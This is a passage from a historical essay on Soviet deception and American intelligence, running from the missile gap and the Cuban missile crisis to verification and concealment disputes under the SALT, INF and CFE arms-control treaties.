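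Gilpatric spoke to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. The extracts in Time's *Our Real Strength* list American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, but give no count of Soviet missiles. He mainly argued that, even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value (Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*).

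Kennedy read the speech in advance, and the secretary of state approved it. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric said the administration wanted the speech to convince Moscow that the United States would meet any threat over Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to build up conventional forces instead of relying on an early nuclear response. He left for Europe right after the speech and found that it had made his talks there easier.

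Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him. A private message would have spared Khrushchev public humiliation but done little to reassure the allies.

### How much of the gap was deception

Khrushchev could claim to have any number of missiles, but Sputnik was much harder to fake. Its launch proved that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to reach America, but not how many more they were building. This achievement made Khrushchev's false claims more credible, and Soviet secrecy prevented foreigners from distinguishing what the Soviet Union had built from what he only claimed it had.

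Soviet secrecy probably did more than Khrushchev's boasts to create the missile gap. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note admitting that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that he would rather not give numbers. His office gave them because defence planners needed them. The Soviet Union had a proven missile and continued testing, and analysts could not see most of the country. Cautious analysts would probably have expected a large force even if Khrushchev had said nothing.

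The Air Force had an interest in high figures, which supported its requests for bombers and missiles, and it leaked them to the press. But in the February 1960 estimate, its forecast of 185 launchers for mid-1961 fell within the majority's range of 140 to 200, which was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force's interest therefore explains the highest figures for later years and the refusal to accept the correction better than it explains the original mistake. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth. Kaplan points out that they had an interest in playing down a threat that would bring money to the Air Force, and that other officials discounted their figures for this reason.

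The Air Force's dissent in September 1961 shows that bluffing could also work indirectly. The Air Force believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, and one reason it gave was that the country's aggressive foreign policy suggested a substantial ICBM force. Khrushchev was acting aggressively partly to hide the fact that he lacked one.

Electoral politics turned an uncertain forecast into a public alarm. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned of a "missile-lag period" that would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the newer estimates dealt with probable rather than possible Soviet forces, and Democrats suspected that the administration had changed the standard to hide a problem. Eisenhower could not give his best evidence without revealing the U-2. Kennedy did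 not invent the figures, though, and the official ones were themselves alarming.

Moscow could have followed the missile gap debate inside the US government through at least one Soviet spy. William Whalen, a US Army colonel working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had access to the national intelligence estimates. Prados believes that Khrushchev therefore knew what American intelligence thought of his forces. That would have helped him a great deal, but Whalen's access does not prove that the estimates reached Khrushchev or shaped what he said.

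### What the bluff gained and cost

The boasts brought Khrushchev attention and prestige and made Western leaders take his threats seriously, but they gained him little over Berlin. His six-month deadline passed in 1959 without a treaty, and Western troops stayed in the city. He may also have hoped to deter an American attack, which Naftali says Soviet leaders feared, but there is little reason to think the bluff prevented one, since Washington showed no sign of planning it.

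Khrushchev had more missiles to back his threats against Western Europe than his threats against the United States. The September 1961 estimate that cut the ICBM figure also confirmed some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of NATO targets in Europe. European governments therefore had good reason to worry about a war over Berlin, regardless of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had.

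Khrushchev claimed a lead in missiles and helped to provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. Bird and Bird write that the missile test and Sputnik led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By the Cuban crisis of October 1962, the United States had 170 ICBMs and about 600 B-52 bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962.

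Much of that build-up went ahead after the administration knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, so the bluff was not its only cause. The Air Force had first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles and later asked for 2,000. McNamara settled on 1,000. Kennedy asked him why the country needed so many when the Soviet Union had so few. In Naftali's summary, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk being behind in four years' time if Moscow began a major programme. The alarm had also created expectations in Congress and the Air Force, which remained after the evidence for it was gone.

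Gilpatric's speech also publicly exposed Khrushchev's weakness. Naftali argues that Khrushchev responded by applying pressure around the world in 1962, and the missiles he sent to Cuba that year were partly an attempt to correct that weakness.

### The return to nuclear testing

While the missile bluff was failing, Soviet officials were secretly preparing to resume nuclear testing. The informal moratorium on tests still held in the summer of 1961, and negotiators were meeting in Geneva to replace it with a treaty. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a gathering of weapons scientists that testing would resume in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected and was overruled. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August, and the first explosion followed two days later. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including one of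 about 50 megatons, the largest explosion ever set off.

The Soviet government broke no treaty by resuming nuclear tests. It had promised in August 1959 not to test again unless the Western powers did, and it could cite French tests since February 1960. Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States also considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. But Soviet diplomats had kept negotiating while Soviet scientists prepared the tests, and a series on that scale must have taken months to organise. Foreign instruments could detect most large explosions but not the preparations for them, which the moratorium did not forbid.

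The tests had practical as well as political uses. Analysts thought they might help prove a lighter warhead for the new ICBMs. The tests also came during what Cabell, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, described to the White House as a series of Soviet measures to display and increase military strength and show readiness to use it.

Washington was less prepared. It resumed underground tests on 15 September, but Gilpatric (1961) was still asking for permission to prepare a full programme of atmospheric tests in *Letter from Gilpatric to President Kennedy, October 9*, mainly to learn how vulnerable American missile sites were. The atmospheric tests did not begin until April 1962.

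In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He considered accepting another pause while staying ready to test at short notice, but argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place. The Soviet government, he said, could assign people to such work in secret and keep them there.

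## Operation Anadyr and the false assurances over Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but its more numerous medium-range missiles could hit American cities from Cuba. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send some there in secret, under the code name Anadyr.

In his memoirs, Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba from a second invasion after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs failed in April 1961. He also wanted to even up the balance of power and preserve Soviet prestige in Latin America. Absher (2009) argues in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* that the balance of power mattered most to Khrushchev. Absher was a junior CIA analyst in 1962 and helped draft the intelligence estimates on Cuba.

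### The plan

Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, and Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, submitted the first general plan on 24 May. Their *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962) proposed a missile division with 24 launchers for the R-12 missile and 16 for the longer-range R-14, which Western intelligence called the SS-4 and SS-5. The division would take 60 missiles and 60 nuclear warheads. According to Absher, the 40 launchers would have doubled the number of Soviet nuclear missiles able to reach the US mainland.

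The force planned for Cuba also included two anti-aircraft divisions, 40 MiG-21 fighters, four motorised rifle regiments, two regiments of cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, bombers, warships and 11 submarines. Malinovsky and Zakharov expected to send about 44,000 servicemen and 1,300 civilians on 70 to 80 merchant ships. The plan Khrushchev approved in July called for 50,874 men. In September planners dropped the submarines and large warships, partly to avoid alarming Washington. About 41,900 men had reached Cuba by late October.

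The Cubans wanted less secrecy. In July Raúl Castro, the Cuban defence minister, initialled a draft treaty on the Soviet forces, which Khrushchev meant to reveal during a visit to Cuba in November. At the end of August Che Guevara took Fidel Castro's revisions to Moscow. The Cubans, according to Hansen, also proposed announcing the deployment to head off an American overreaction, but Khrushchev talked them out of it.

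An open treaty with Cuba would have been harder for Kennedy to condemn, because the United States had put missiles in Turkey and Italy by agreement with those governments. But announcing the deployment would also have given him time to stop the ships before any missile was ready to fire. Khrushchev told Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy premier, that he would install the missiles in September and October and inform Kennedy by letter after the congressional elections in November. He expected Kennedy to accept missiles that were already in place, as the Soviet Union had accepted the ones in Turkey.

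Mikoyan doubted that the operation would stay secret or that the Americans would accept it. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, warned of "a political explosion in the United States". But Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the missile forces, believed his men could install the missiles unnoticed. Sharaf Rashidov, the party leader in Uzbekistan, thought the missiles would blend in with the palm trees.

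### Concealing the shipment

At first only five officers on the General Staff worked on the plan. A colonel with good handwriting wrote it out so that no typist would see it, and couriers carried every message by hand, which left no coded traffic for the Americans to intercept.

The code name came from a river in far north-eastern Siberia. Officers told the troops only that they were going to a cold region, and told missile engineers that they were taking intercontinental missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island used for nuclear tests. The May plan had specified tropical uniforms, but many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. One general was still puzzled by the winter clothing when he reached Cuba.

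The advance parties travelled under agricultural cover. Rashidov led a delegation of farming experts to Havana on 29 May, which included Biryuzov as "Engineer Petrov". In July, 67 military specialists flew in as machine operators and irrigation experts. They knew nothing about these jobs, and their superiors told them to pick up the basics from the few real specialists on the flight.

Trains took men and equipment by night to eight ports in the north and on the Black Sea, where nobody could write, telephone or leave the area. Crews stowed most weapons below deck and put tractors and harvesters on top. They boarded up other equipment with planks to look like part of the ship, and covered crated missiles with metal sheets to defeat infrared photography. Captains learned their destination from sealed orders they opened in the Atlantic. They had already given the authorities at the Black Sea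 exits false ports of departure and false cargo weights, and had often named Conakry, in Guinea, as their destination. To keep Turkish pilots from coming aboard in the straits, crews lowered them parcels of vodka and caviar.

Most voyages lasted 18 to 20 days. The soldiers stayed below covered hatches, in temperatures of about 50°C, and came up in small groups at night for a few minutes of air. At Mariel, one of the ports that received missiles, Soviet troops built a cinder-block wall around the unloading area, and everyone living within a mile of the waterfront had to move out. Missiles went inland at night. The soldiers wore civilian clothes, and their escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in Spanish. But the missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes as they passed through small towns, and people talked about it.

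Hansen reports that Soviet and Cuban planners exploited the CIA's distrust of exile groups in Miami by leaking accurate information to them. Cuban intelligence also held back some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them through in late September. The story comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, and the letters arrived too late to affect the main American estimate, which the agencies approved on 19 September.

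Analysts had also learned to distrust such reports independently of any Cuban effort to discredit them. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (2017), American intelligence received more than 200 reports of missiles or atomic weapons in Cuba before January 1962, months before Khrushchev thought of sending any. Absher denies that the CIA ignored the exiles and says some of its best reports came from them. Nobody he knew in his office believed the cargoes were merely agricultural. They could see that a military build-up was under way but could not tell whether it included long-range missiles.

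### What Soviet officials told Washington

While the ships were sailing, Soviet representatives gave the Kennedy administration a series of assurances. In these exchanges, "offensive" weapons meant mainly missiles that could strike the United States.

| Date in 1962 | Speaker and listener | Assurance | Did the speaker know of the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general | No surface-to-surface missiles or offensive weapons would go to Cuba | Apparently not |
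| 6 and 7 September | Dobrynin to Theodore Sorensen, a White House adviser, and Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the UN | Soviet military aid was defensive | Apparently not |
| 11 September | TASS, for the Soviet government | The arms were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes" | The leadership did |
| 6 October (Absher) or 17 October (Hansen) | Georgi Bolshakov, an intelligence officer, to Robert Kennedy | "no missile capable of reaching the United States will be placed in Cuba" (Absher's wording) | Probably not, but Khrushchev, who sent the message, did |
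| 13 October | Dobrynin to Chester Bowles of the State Department | Moscow did not intend to put offensive weapons in Cuba | Apparently not |
| 18 October | Gromyko to President Kennedy | Soviet specialists were training Cubans only in defensive arms | Yes |

Dobrynin's first assurance was partly true. No long-range missiles were in Cuba on 4 September, because the first R-12s landed at Mariel on the 8th, but his promise about the future was false. On 23 October, the day after the president announced the discovery of the missiles on television, Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy to complain. His *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) records Dobrynin's reply that, as far as he knew, there were still no missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962) omits this reply and says he refused to discuss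 what his government had told him. He had an obvious reason to leave out an admission of ignorance, and War on the Rocks concludes that his government had lied to him.

The TASS statement was cleverer, because the Soviet leadership could argue that the missiles were defensive, since they might deter an invasion of Cuba. TASS added that Soviet rockets were so powerful that there was no need to look for sites for them abroad, which was misleading even if technically defensible. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the USSR MFA* (Alekseev, 1962) reports that Raúl Castro, who knew about the missiles, told the ambassador on the day of the statement that the Cuban leadership had greeted it with great enthusiasm.

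Bolshakov, the Kennedys' back channel to Khrushchev, had met Robert Kennedy more than a dozen times. In July he asked that American aircraft stop "harassing" Soviet ships, to improve relations. According to Absher, Khrushchev gave Bolshakov the assurance about missiles during a holiday on the Black Sea in mid-September, and Mikoyan added that only anti-aircraft missiles were going to Cuba. Bolshakov repeated the assurance to an American journalist the day after he saw Robert Kennedy, so that the president could have it in writing. If Absher's date is right, the message arrived while it could still mislead the president, but on Hansen's date he had already heard about the photographs. Mikoyan's remark suggests that he and Khrushchev told Bolshakov the story they wanted him to pass on.

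Gromyko knew about the deployment when he met Kennedy on 18 October. According to notes by the secretary of the Defence Council, he attended a meeting with Khrushchev on 25 May and the session of the party leadership that gave final approval on 10 June. He read to Kennedy from a prepared text. In the American record, *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962), he stresses the word "defensive" and adds that the Soviet Union would never have agreed to any other kind of help. His own report, *From the cable on the conversation between Gromyko and Kennedy* (Gromyko, 1962), gives much the same account of what he said.

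Kennedy was also concealing what he knew. He had known about the missiles for two days, but he told Gromyko that he took the Soviet description of the weapons at face value. He also read out part of his public warning of 4 September against offensive missiles. If this was a hint, Gromyko missed it. The next day he told Moscow that the situation was "completely satisfactory" and an American attack on Cuba "almost impossible to imagine" (Gromyko, 1962, *Telegram from Soviet Foreign Minister A.A. Gromyko to the CC CPSU*).

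The most direct denials came from Dobrynin and Bolshakov, who probably believed them, while Gromyko relied on an ambiguous word. Whether or not Moscow planned this, an uninformed messenger is useful to a deceiver because he can sound sincere and cannot reveal the secret. But Khrushchev, who knew the truth, also lied outright in his personal message.

### Why discovery took five weeks

In the estimate of 19 September, analysts acknowledged that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that it would probably not send them. Moscow had never put such missiles outside the Soviet bloc, and the analysts assumed Khrushchev understood how strongly Kennedy would react. They thought a submarine base was more likely.

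John McCone, the director of central intelligence, disagreed. Between 10 and 23 August he warned the president or his senior advisers four times that the Soviets intended to deploy missiles. New anti-aircraft sites were going up where there were no airfields to defend, and he inferred, without direct evidence, that they were there to stop American aircraft from seeing something more important. He then left to get married and pressed his case by cable from his honeymoon in France. Shortly before the estimate went out, Sherman Kent asked each member of his estimates staff for an opinion, and as Absher remembers it, nobody sided with McCone.

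Photographs of the sites could have settled the question, but on 10 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, resisted further U-2 flights over Cuba. China had just shot down a U-2 flown by a Taiwanese pilot, and they feared a similar loss while the UN was in session and elections were approaching. The compromise kept the aircraft at least 25 miles offshore. Bad weather forced one flight to turn back, and four flights between 26 September and 7 October found more anti-aircraft sites but no long-range missiles. No U-2 crossed the interior from 5 September to 14 October. A Corona satellite passed over western Cuba on 1 October, but its pictures were too coarse and the weather was poor.

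The gap in aerial photography also distorted the analysis. Absher recalls that his colleagues assumed the U-2s had looked for missile sites and found none. Kent was reassured when told that a missile expert had checked five suggestive reports from the ground against aerial photographs, but there were no recent photographs of the interior.

Still, the gap does not explain the whole delay. According to Absher's chronology, work on the R-12 sites near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, began only between 15 and 20 September. A flight there before the estimate would probably have found nothing, but flights later in the month might have led to the discovery two or three weeks sooner.

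McCone returned on 23 September and was alarmed by a map showing how little of Cuba the U-2s had covered. An agent on the island had meanwhile reported, in secret writing, that Soviet troops seemed to be doing secret missile work in a heavily guarded area near San Cristóbal. McCone pushed for flights over the interior. On 9 October a White House committee backed them, with the San Cristóbal area as the first target, and the president agreed. Human reporting therefore guided the aircraft to the missiles, despite any attempt to discredit it.

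A later inquiry led by James Killian called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise" but did not mention Soviet deception. Hansen considers this a serious omission and believes that analysts trained to recognise deception would have found the missiles much earlier. Such training might have helped them question their assumptions about Khrushchev, but they already knew the Soviets were hiding weapons, and they still needed reconnaissance flights over the right places.

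### What the flight found and missed

On 14 October Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes over western Cuba. Photo interpreters identified R-12 missiles the next day, and Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of the 16th. Technical manuals that Penkovsky had passed to the West helped the interpreters judge when each site would be ready, so Kennedy knew roughly how long he had to decide.

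The planners had taken great care to conceal the voyage but did little to hide the missile sites, which were easy to recognise from the air. The sites had no fences, the palms were too sparse to hide heavy equipment, and the crews put nets over the missiles only after Kennedy revealed the discovery on 22 October.

The concealment of the troops worked much better. Cuba held 41,900 Soviet troops, about four times the American intelligence estimate. The Americans also failed to confirm that nuclear warheads for short-range weapons had reached the island. On 7 September, three days after Kennedy's first public warning, Khrushchev had approved sending nuclear bombs for six Il-28 aircraft and three battalions of Luna rockets, which had a range of only 20 to 25 miles. The original plan already included cruise missiles. The freighter *Indigirka* delivered the first nuclear warheads on 4 October.

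The short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba could have turned an American landing into a nuclear war. The Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, at first had oral permission to use them against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. According to General Anatoli Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, Moscow withdrew that permission hours before Kennedy's speech. Absher believes that American bombing and an invasion were 48 to 72 hours away when Khrushchev gave in on 28 October. Because the warheads were secret, they could not deter an invasion. American officials learned of them only in 1992, from former Soviet officers.

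### Checking the withdrawal

Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles under United Nations inspection, but Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors. Instead, American aircraft photographed the empty sites, and Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on their decks so that American ships and aircraft could count them on the way home. The Americans counted 42, the number Soviet negotiators had declared. The count confirmed what had left but could not prove that nothing remained, and the Soviets took the short-range warheads home uncounted. Because there was no inspection in Cuba, Kennedy never turned his conditional promise not to invade into a formal guarantee.

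As a secret part of the settlement, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, provided Moscow kept the arrangement quiet. According to the National Security Archive, Bundy and Rusk insisted for years that he had given only an informal assurance.

The false assurances badly damaged personal trust. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that President Kennedy had relied on them when he told Americans the weapons were defensive, and now felt deceived. According to an editor's note to Dobrynin's cable of 5 November, the Kennedys stopped using Bolshakov because they concluded that Moscow had misled them through him. They replaced him with Dobrynin, who had also given false assurances but had apparently been as poorly informed as they were.

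The two governments also needed a faster and more reliable way to communicate. The Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how, at the height of the crisis, one offer reached the White House through a Soviet agent who had approached a television reporter. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link. Either side could still use it to deceive the other, but it reduced the danger that one would act while a message was still on its way.

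The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August. Because it left out underground tests, Kennedy could sign it without relying on Khrushchev's word.

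## Concealment and evasion under the SALT, INF and CFE treaties

Under the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in May 1972, each side could count the other's launchers by satellite instead of relying on its word. This worked only if the satellites could see the launchers, so the negotiators added a rule against hiding them.

### The rule and its exemption

Article V of the interim agreement on offensive weapons, reprinted in *1972 SALT I* (1972), contains the same ban on interference and deliberate concealment as Article XII of the ABM Treaty. Article XV of SALT II repeats the ban.

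Each version of the obligation adds that it requires no changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always covered its submarines against the snow could continue to do so. But the exemption favoured the more secretive side, and because the agreements did not list the existing practices, either government could claim that a new cover was one of them. The words "deliberate" and "impede" were also open to dispute, because a tent over a silo keeps out rain as well as blocking cameras, and some concealment does not stop the other side from counting.

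A state violates a treaty when it does something the text forbids. It evades the treaty's purpose when it keeps to a defensible reading of the text but uses secrecy or last-minute changes to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. It can also lawfully use a gap that both sides knew about when they signed.

The Soviet SS-19 missile is an example of a known gap in the SALT I interim agreement. The agreement barred converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but Soviet negotiators refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the US delegation declared that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one. The Soviet side made clear that it disagreed, and later deployed the larger SS-19. At a closed hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*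 (1979), Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on the negotiations, said that nobody should have dreamed the agreement solved the SS-19 problem. Some senators felt misled, mainly by how their own government had presented the agreement.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to work out procedures and discuss suspected breaches. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner, a deputy and advisers from each side. Under its rules, the proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The US president decided which questions the American side would raise.

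The commission first discussed compliance at a special session in early 1975, at the request of the United States. By 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance questions. A State Department report printed with the hearing describes how each one ended.

| American question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| New silos of an unfamiliar design, first noticed in 1973 | Washington accepted in 1977 that they were launch-control posts, as Moscow had said |
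| Growing concealment around strategic weapons in 1974 | The growth stopped in early 1975 |
| Size of the SS-19 | The commission left it to the SALT II negotiators |
| An air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles | Moscow denied testing it for missile defence, and the activity soon stopped |
| Inaccurate Soviet notice about dismantling surplus missile-defence test launchers | Washington asked for more care; the launchers were already out of use |
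| A new missile-defence radar on Kamchatka | Moscow acknowledged Kamchatka as a test range, and the two sides clarified the rules for new ranges |
| Late dismantling of 41 old missile launchers | Moscow admitted the delay and held back new submarines until it had caught up |
| A large net over a test silo in 1977 | Moscow denied that the rule applied but removed the net |

Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as US commissioner, told the committee that in every case either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. It is fairer to credit the commission with resolving seven of the eight cases, because the SALT II negotiators settled the SS-19 question by making that missile the upper limit for a light missile. Buchheim was also defending the commission's record while the Senate considered SALT II.

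The Soviet Union could have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers, and it had four months to finish dismantling each one. In early 1976 it fell behind, and told the Americans before they could raise the matter. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the agreed procedures, and the only violation he knew of. A CIA official testified that there was no evidence of more working launchers than the agreement allowed. The year before, American analysts had expected Moscow to report six submarine launchers above 740. It reported 23, and the analysts checked and found the figure was correct.

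Privacy helped the commission because officials could ask about an ambiguous photograph without newspapers reporting a violation. The Soviet side objected strongly to leaks and to Washington's publication of a compliance paper in 1978. But Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the public would sooner believe a specific, unanswered charge than a general assurance that all was well. The Soviet commissioners insisted on raising about as many complaints as they received, though Graybeal thought only one of theirs was a real concern.

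The commission had less success in the 1980s, most conspicuously over the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

### Shelters, nets and covers

Graybeal took seriously the Soviet complaint about American shelters over Minuteman missile silos. Between 1962 and 1972, construction crews used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather. In 1973, while strengthening the silos, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. Soviet officials said these shelters could count as deliberate concealment.

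The United States replied that the shelters only protected against the weather, and in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. Moscow still objected, adding in November 1978 that the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from launchers for the multiple-warhead version, which SALT II would limit separately. Washington stopped using the shelters in May 1979. The two sides then wrote into SALT II a ban on any shelter over a silo that impeded verification, whatever its purpose.

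The American explanation was probably true, but Soviet analysts could not test it from a satellite photograph, and neither side could send anyone to look inside the other's facilities. American analysts had the same difficulty with the Soviet launch-control posts. The Soviet government had described them accurately, but the US government took years to accept the description.

The increase in Soviet concealment in 1974 is harder to judge because the State Department report does not list the measures involved. American critics complained of canvas covers over missile submarines in northern shipyards, among other things. One of their papers, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, alleges a "massive" Soviet camouflage effort after 1972. The State Department found that the concealment had not prevented verification but might if it kept growing. Old habits alone would not explain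 an increase two years after the agreements, but the Soviets also had more to hide by then because new missiles were entering service.

### Telemetry encryption

Instruments on a test missile measure its acceleration, fuel use and other quantities in flight and radio these readings, called telemetry, to the ground so that engineers can assess its performance. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union intercepted telemetry from each other's tests.

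Telemetry can help an outsider estimate a missile's weight. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so an analyst who knows the thrust and acceleration can calculate the missile's mass at each moment. Measurements from the end of the flight, when most of the fuel has gone, help analysts estimate the throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. Small changes in the releasing device's motion can show when it releases a warhead or simulates a release.

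SALT II set limits that photographs of closed silos could not verify. Under the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, for example, the largest Soviet missile could carry no more than ten warheads, and each releasing manoeuvre in a test counted as a warhead even if none was released. Each side could introduce only one new type of light intercontinental missile, and changes of more than five per cent in weight or throw-weight could make an existing missile count as new.

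The treaty nevertheless allowed encryption in general. It banned deliberate denial of telemetry, including by encryption, only "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Graybeal defended the vague wording because a list of protected measurements would have revealed to Moscow which signals the Americans could intercept and needed. Edward Rowny, the general who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, considered it a bad concession. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he called it a "Catch 22" because Soviet negotiators promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions but refused to include the things he wanted covered.

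In July 1979 the State Department said that Soviet encoding of test data had not impeded verification of the interim agreement. In January 1984 the Reagan administration charged that the encoding of later tests violated SALT II, and it reaffirmed the charge in a report of February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). The main concern was a new missile, the SS-25. Moscow said it was an improved version of the older SS-13 and so did not count as the one new type it was allowed. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, Soviet engineers encrypted more than 90 per cent of the missile's test data. A senator's list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record gives a figure of 95 to 100 per cent across Soviet tests. Both figures come from campaigners against Soviet conduct under SALT, but heavy encryption would have made the Soviet claim about the SS-25 difficult to check.

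The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that a Soviet foreign ministry spokesman had rejected the American charges in general as "unsubstantiated and groundless". Soviet representatives also argued that the treaty permitted encryption and asked which missing data the Americans needed. Washington would not specify because, as Graybeal had warned in 1979, discussing telemetry could become a "slippery slope" towards revealing American intelligence methods.

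The American charge was plausible, since the treaty limited throw-weight and the data were relevant to those limits. But to prove it, the United States would have had to show what it could not measure by radar or other means. Moscow also had an ordinary reason to encrypt more. In the mid-1970s Christopher Boyce, an employee of a Californian contractor, had sold it secrets about American satellites that intercepted such signals. Encrypting for that reason could still have broken the treaty if it impeded verification.

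START I, signed in July 1991, removed the need to argue about particular measurements. Article X required each side to broadcast all telemetry from flight tests of its long-range missiles, and banned encryption and jamming with narrow exceptions. Each side also had to give the other recordings of the data and the information needed to interpret them. Any encrypted signal outside the exceptions was now a breach, and either government could complain about it without revealing what it could intercept.

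### The SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk

The SS-16 was an intercontinental missile designed for a mobile launcher. Its first two stages closely resembled the shorter-range SS-20, so American officials feared that a stock of SS-16 parts would let the Soviet Union turn SS-20s into intercontinental missiles. Moscow promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

American assessments of whether the Soviet Union kept its promise not to deploy the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, varied widely. In July 1979 the State Department said it did not believe the Soviet Union had deployed any mobile intercontinental missiles. That September, Senator John Glenn cited a magazine report of 40 SS-16s in service, and censors deleted a CIA official's answer from the transcript. A list in the Congressional Record gives a figure of 100 to 200 at the Plesetsk test range. A February 1985 report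 called deployment a probable violation. By early 1986, according to Gertz (1986), the administration had seen signs that Soviet crews were probably removing the missiles.

According to Russian accounts published after the Cold War, about 40 SS-16s were on duty near Plesetsk from 1976 until the mid-1980s. If so, the State Department was wrong in 1979 and the largest American estimate was several times too high. The deployment would have been legal when it began, because the interim agreement did not ban mobile missiles. Keeping the missiles in service after June 1979 would have broken the SALT II promise, although the treaty never entered into force and both governments had only pledged to respect it.

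The SALT II figures also raise a question about Soviet honesty. They listed 1,398 fixed Soviet intercontinental launchers and no mobile ones. Moscow could have argued that launchers at Plesetsk were for testing or training, which the treaty did not count, but that argument would fail if the missiles were on combat duty.

### The undisclosed SS-23s

The INF Treaty of 1987 provided for inspections and detailed data, but the Soviet side could omit a relevant fact. The treaty required the destruction of the SS-23, a mobile missile that Soviet officials said could fly only 400 kilometres. Soviet crews destroyed their declared stock by the end of October 1989. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it had 24 of the missiles, and it emerged that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too.

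Moscow said it had transferred the missiles to its allies before signing the INF Treaty, for use with conventional warheads. The treaty required the two superpowers to eliminate their own missiles but did not bind their allies, so by Moscow's account it did not cover the transferred missiles.

The United States did not know about the gap when it negotiated the INF Treaty. Soviet officials had pressed hard over 72 Pershing 1A missiles, which belonged to West Germany and carried American nuclear warheads, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised to scrap them. Neither those officials nor their superiors mentioned similar missiles held by East European states. Washington accused Moscow of bad faith, and the silence was at least an evasion of the treaty's purpose. The Soviet Union might also have broken the treaty if its forces held nuclear warheads ready for the allied missiles, as American officials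 suspected and Moscow denied. Inspectors could not have found the missiles by visiting the sites on the Soviet list, because the missiles were in other countries.

### Equipment under the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty of November 1990 limited conventional weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before signing it, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the treaty did not limit them or require their destruction. The move was lawful and served part of the treaty's purpose, since a tank in Siberia could not join a surprise attack on Germany. But Western governments had expected the Soviet Union to destroy much of this equipment under the treaty, and a future Soviet government could bring it back by rail.

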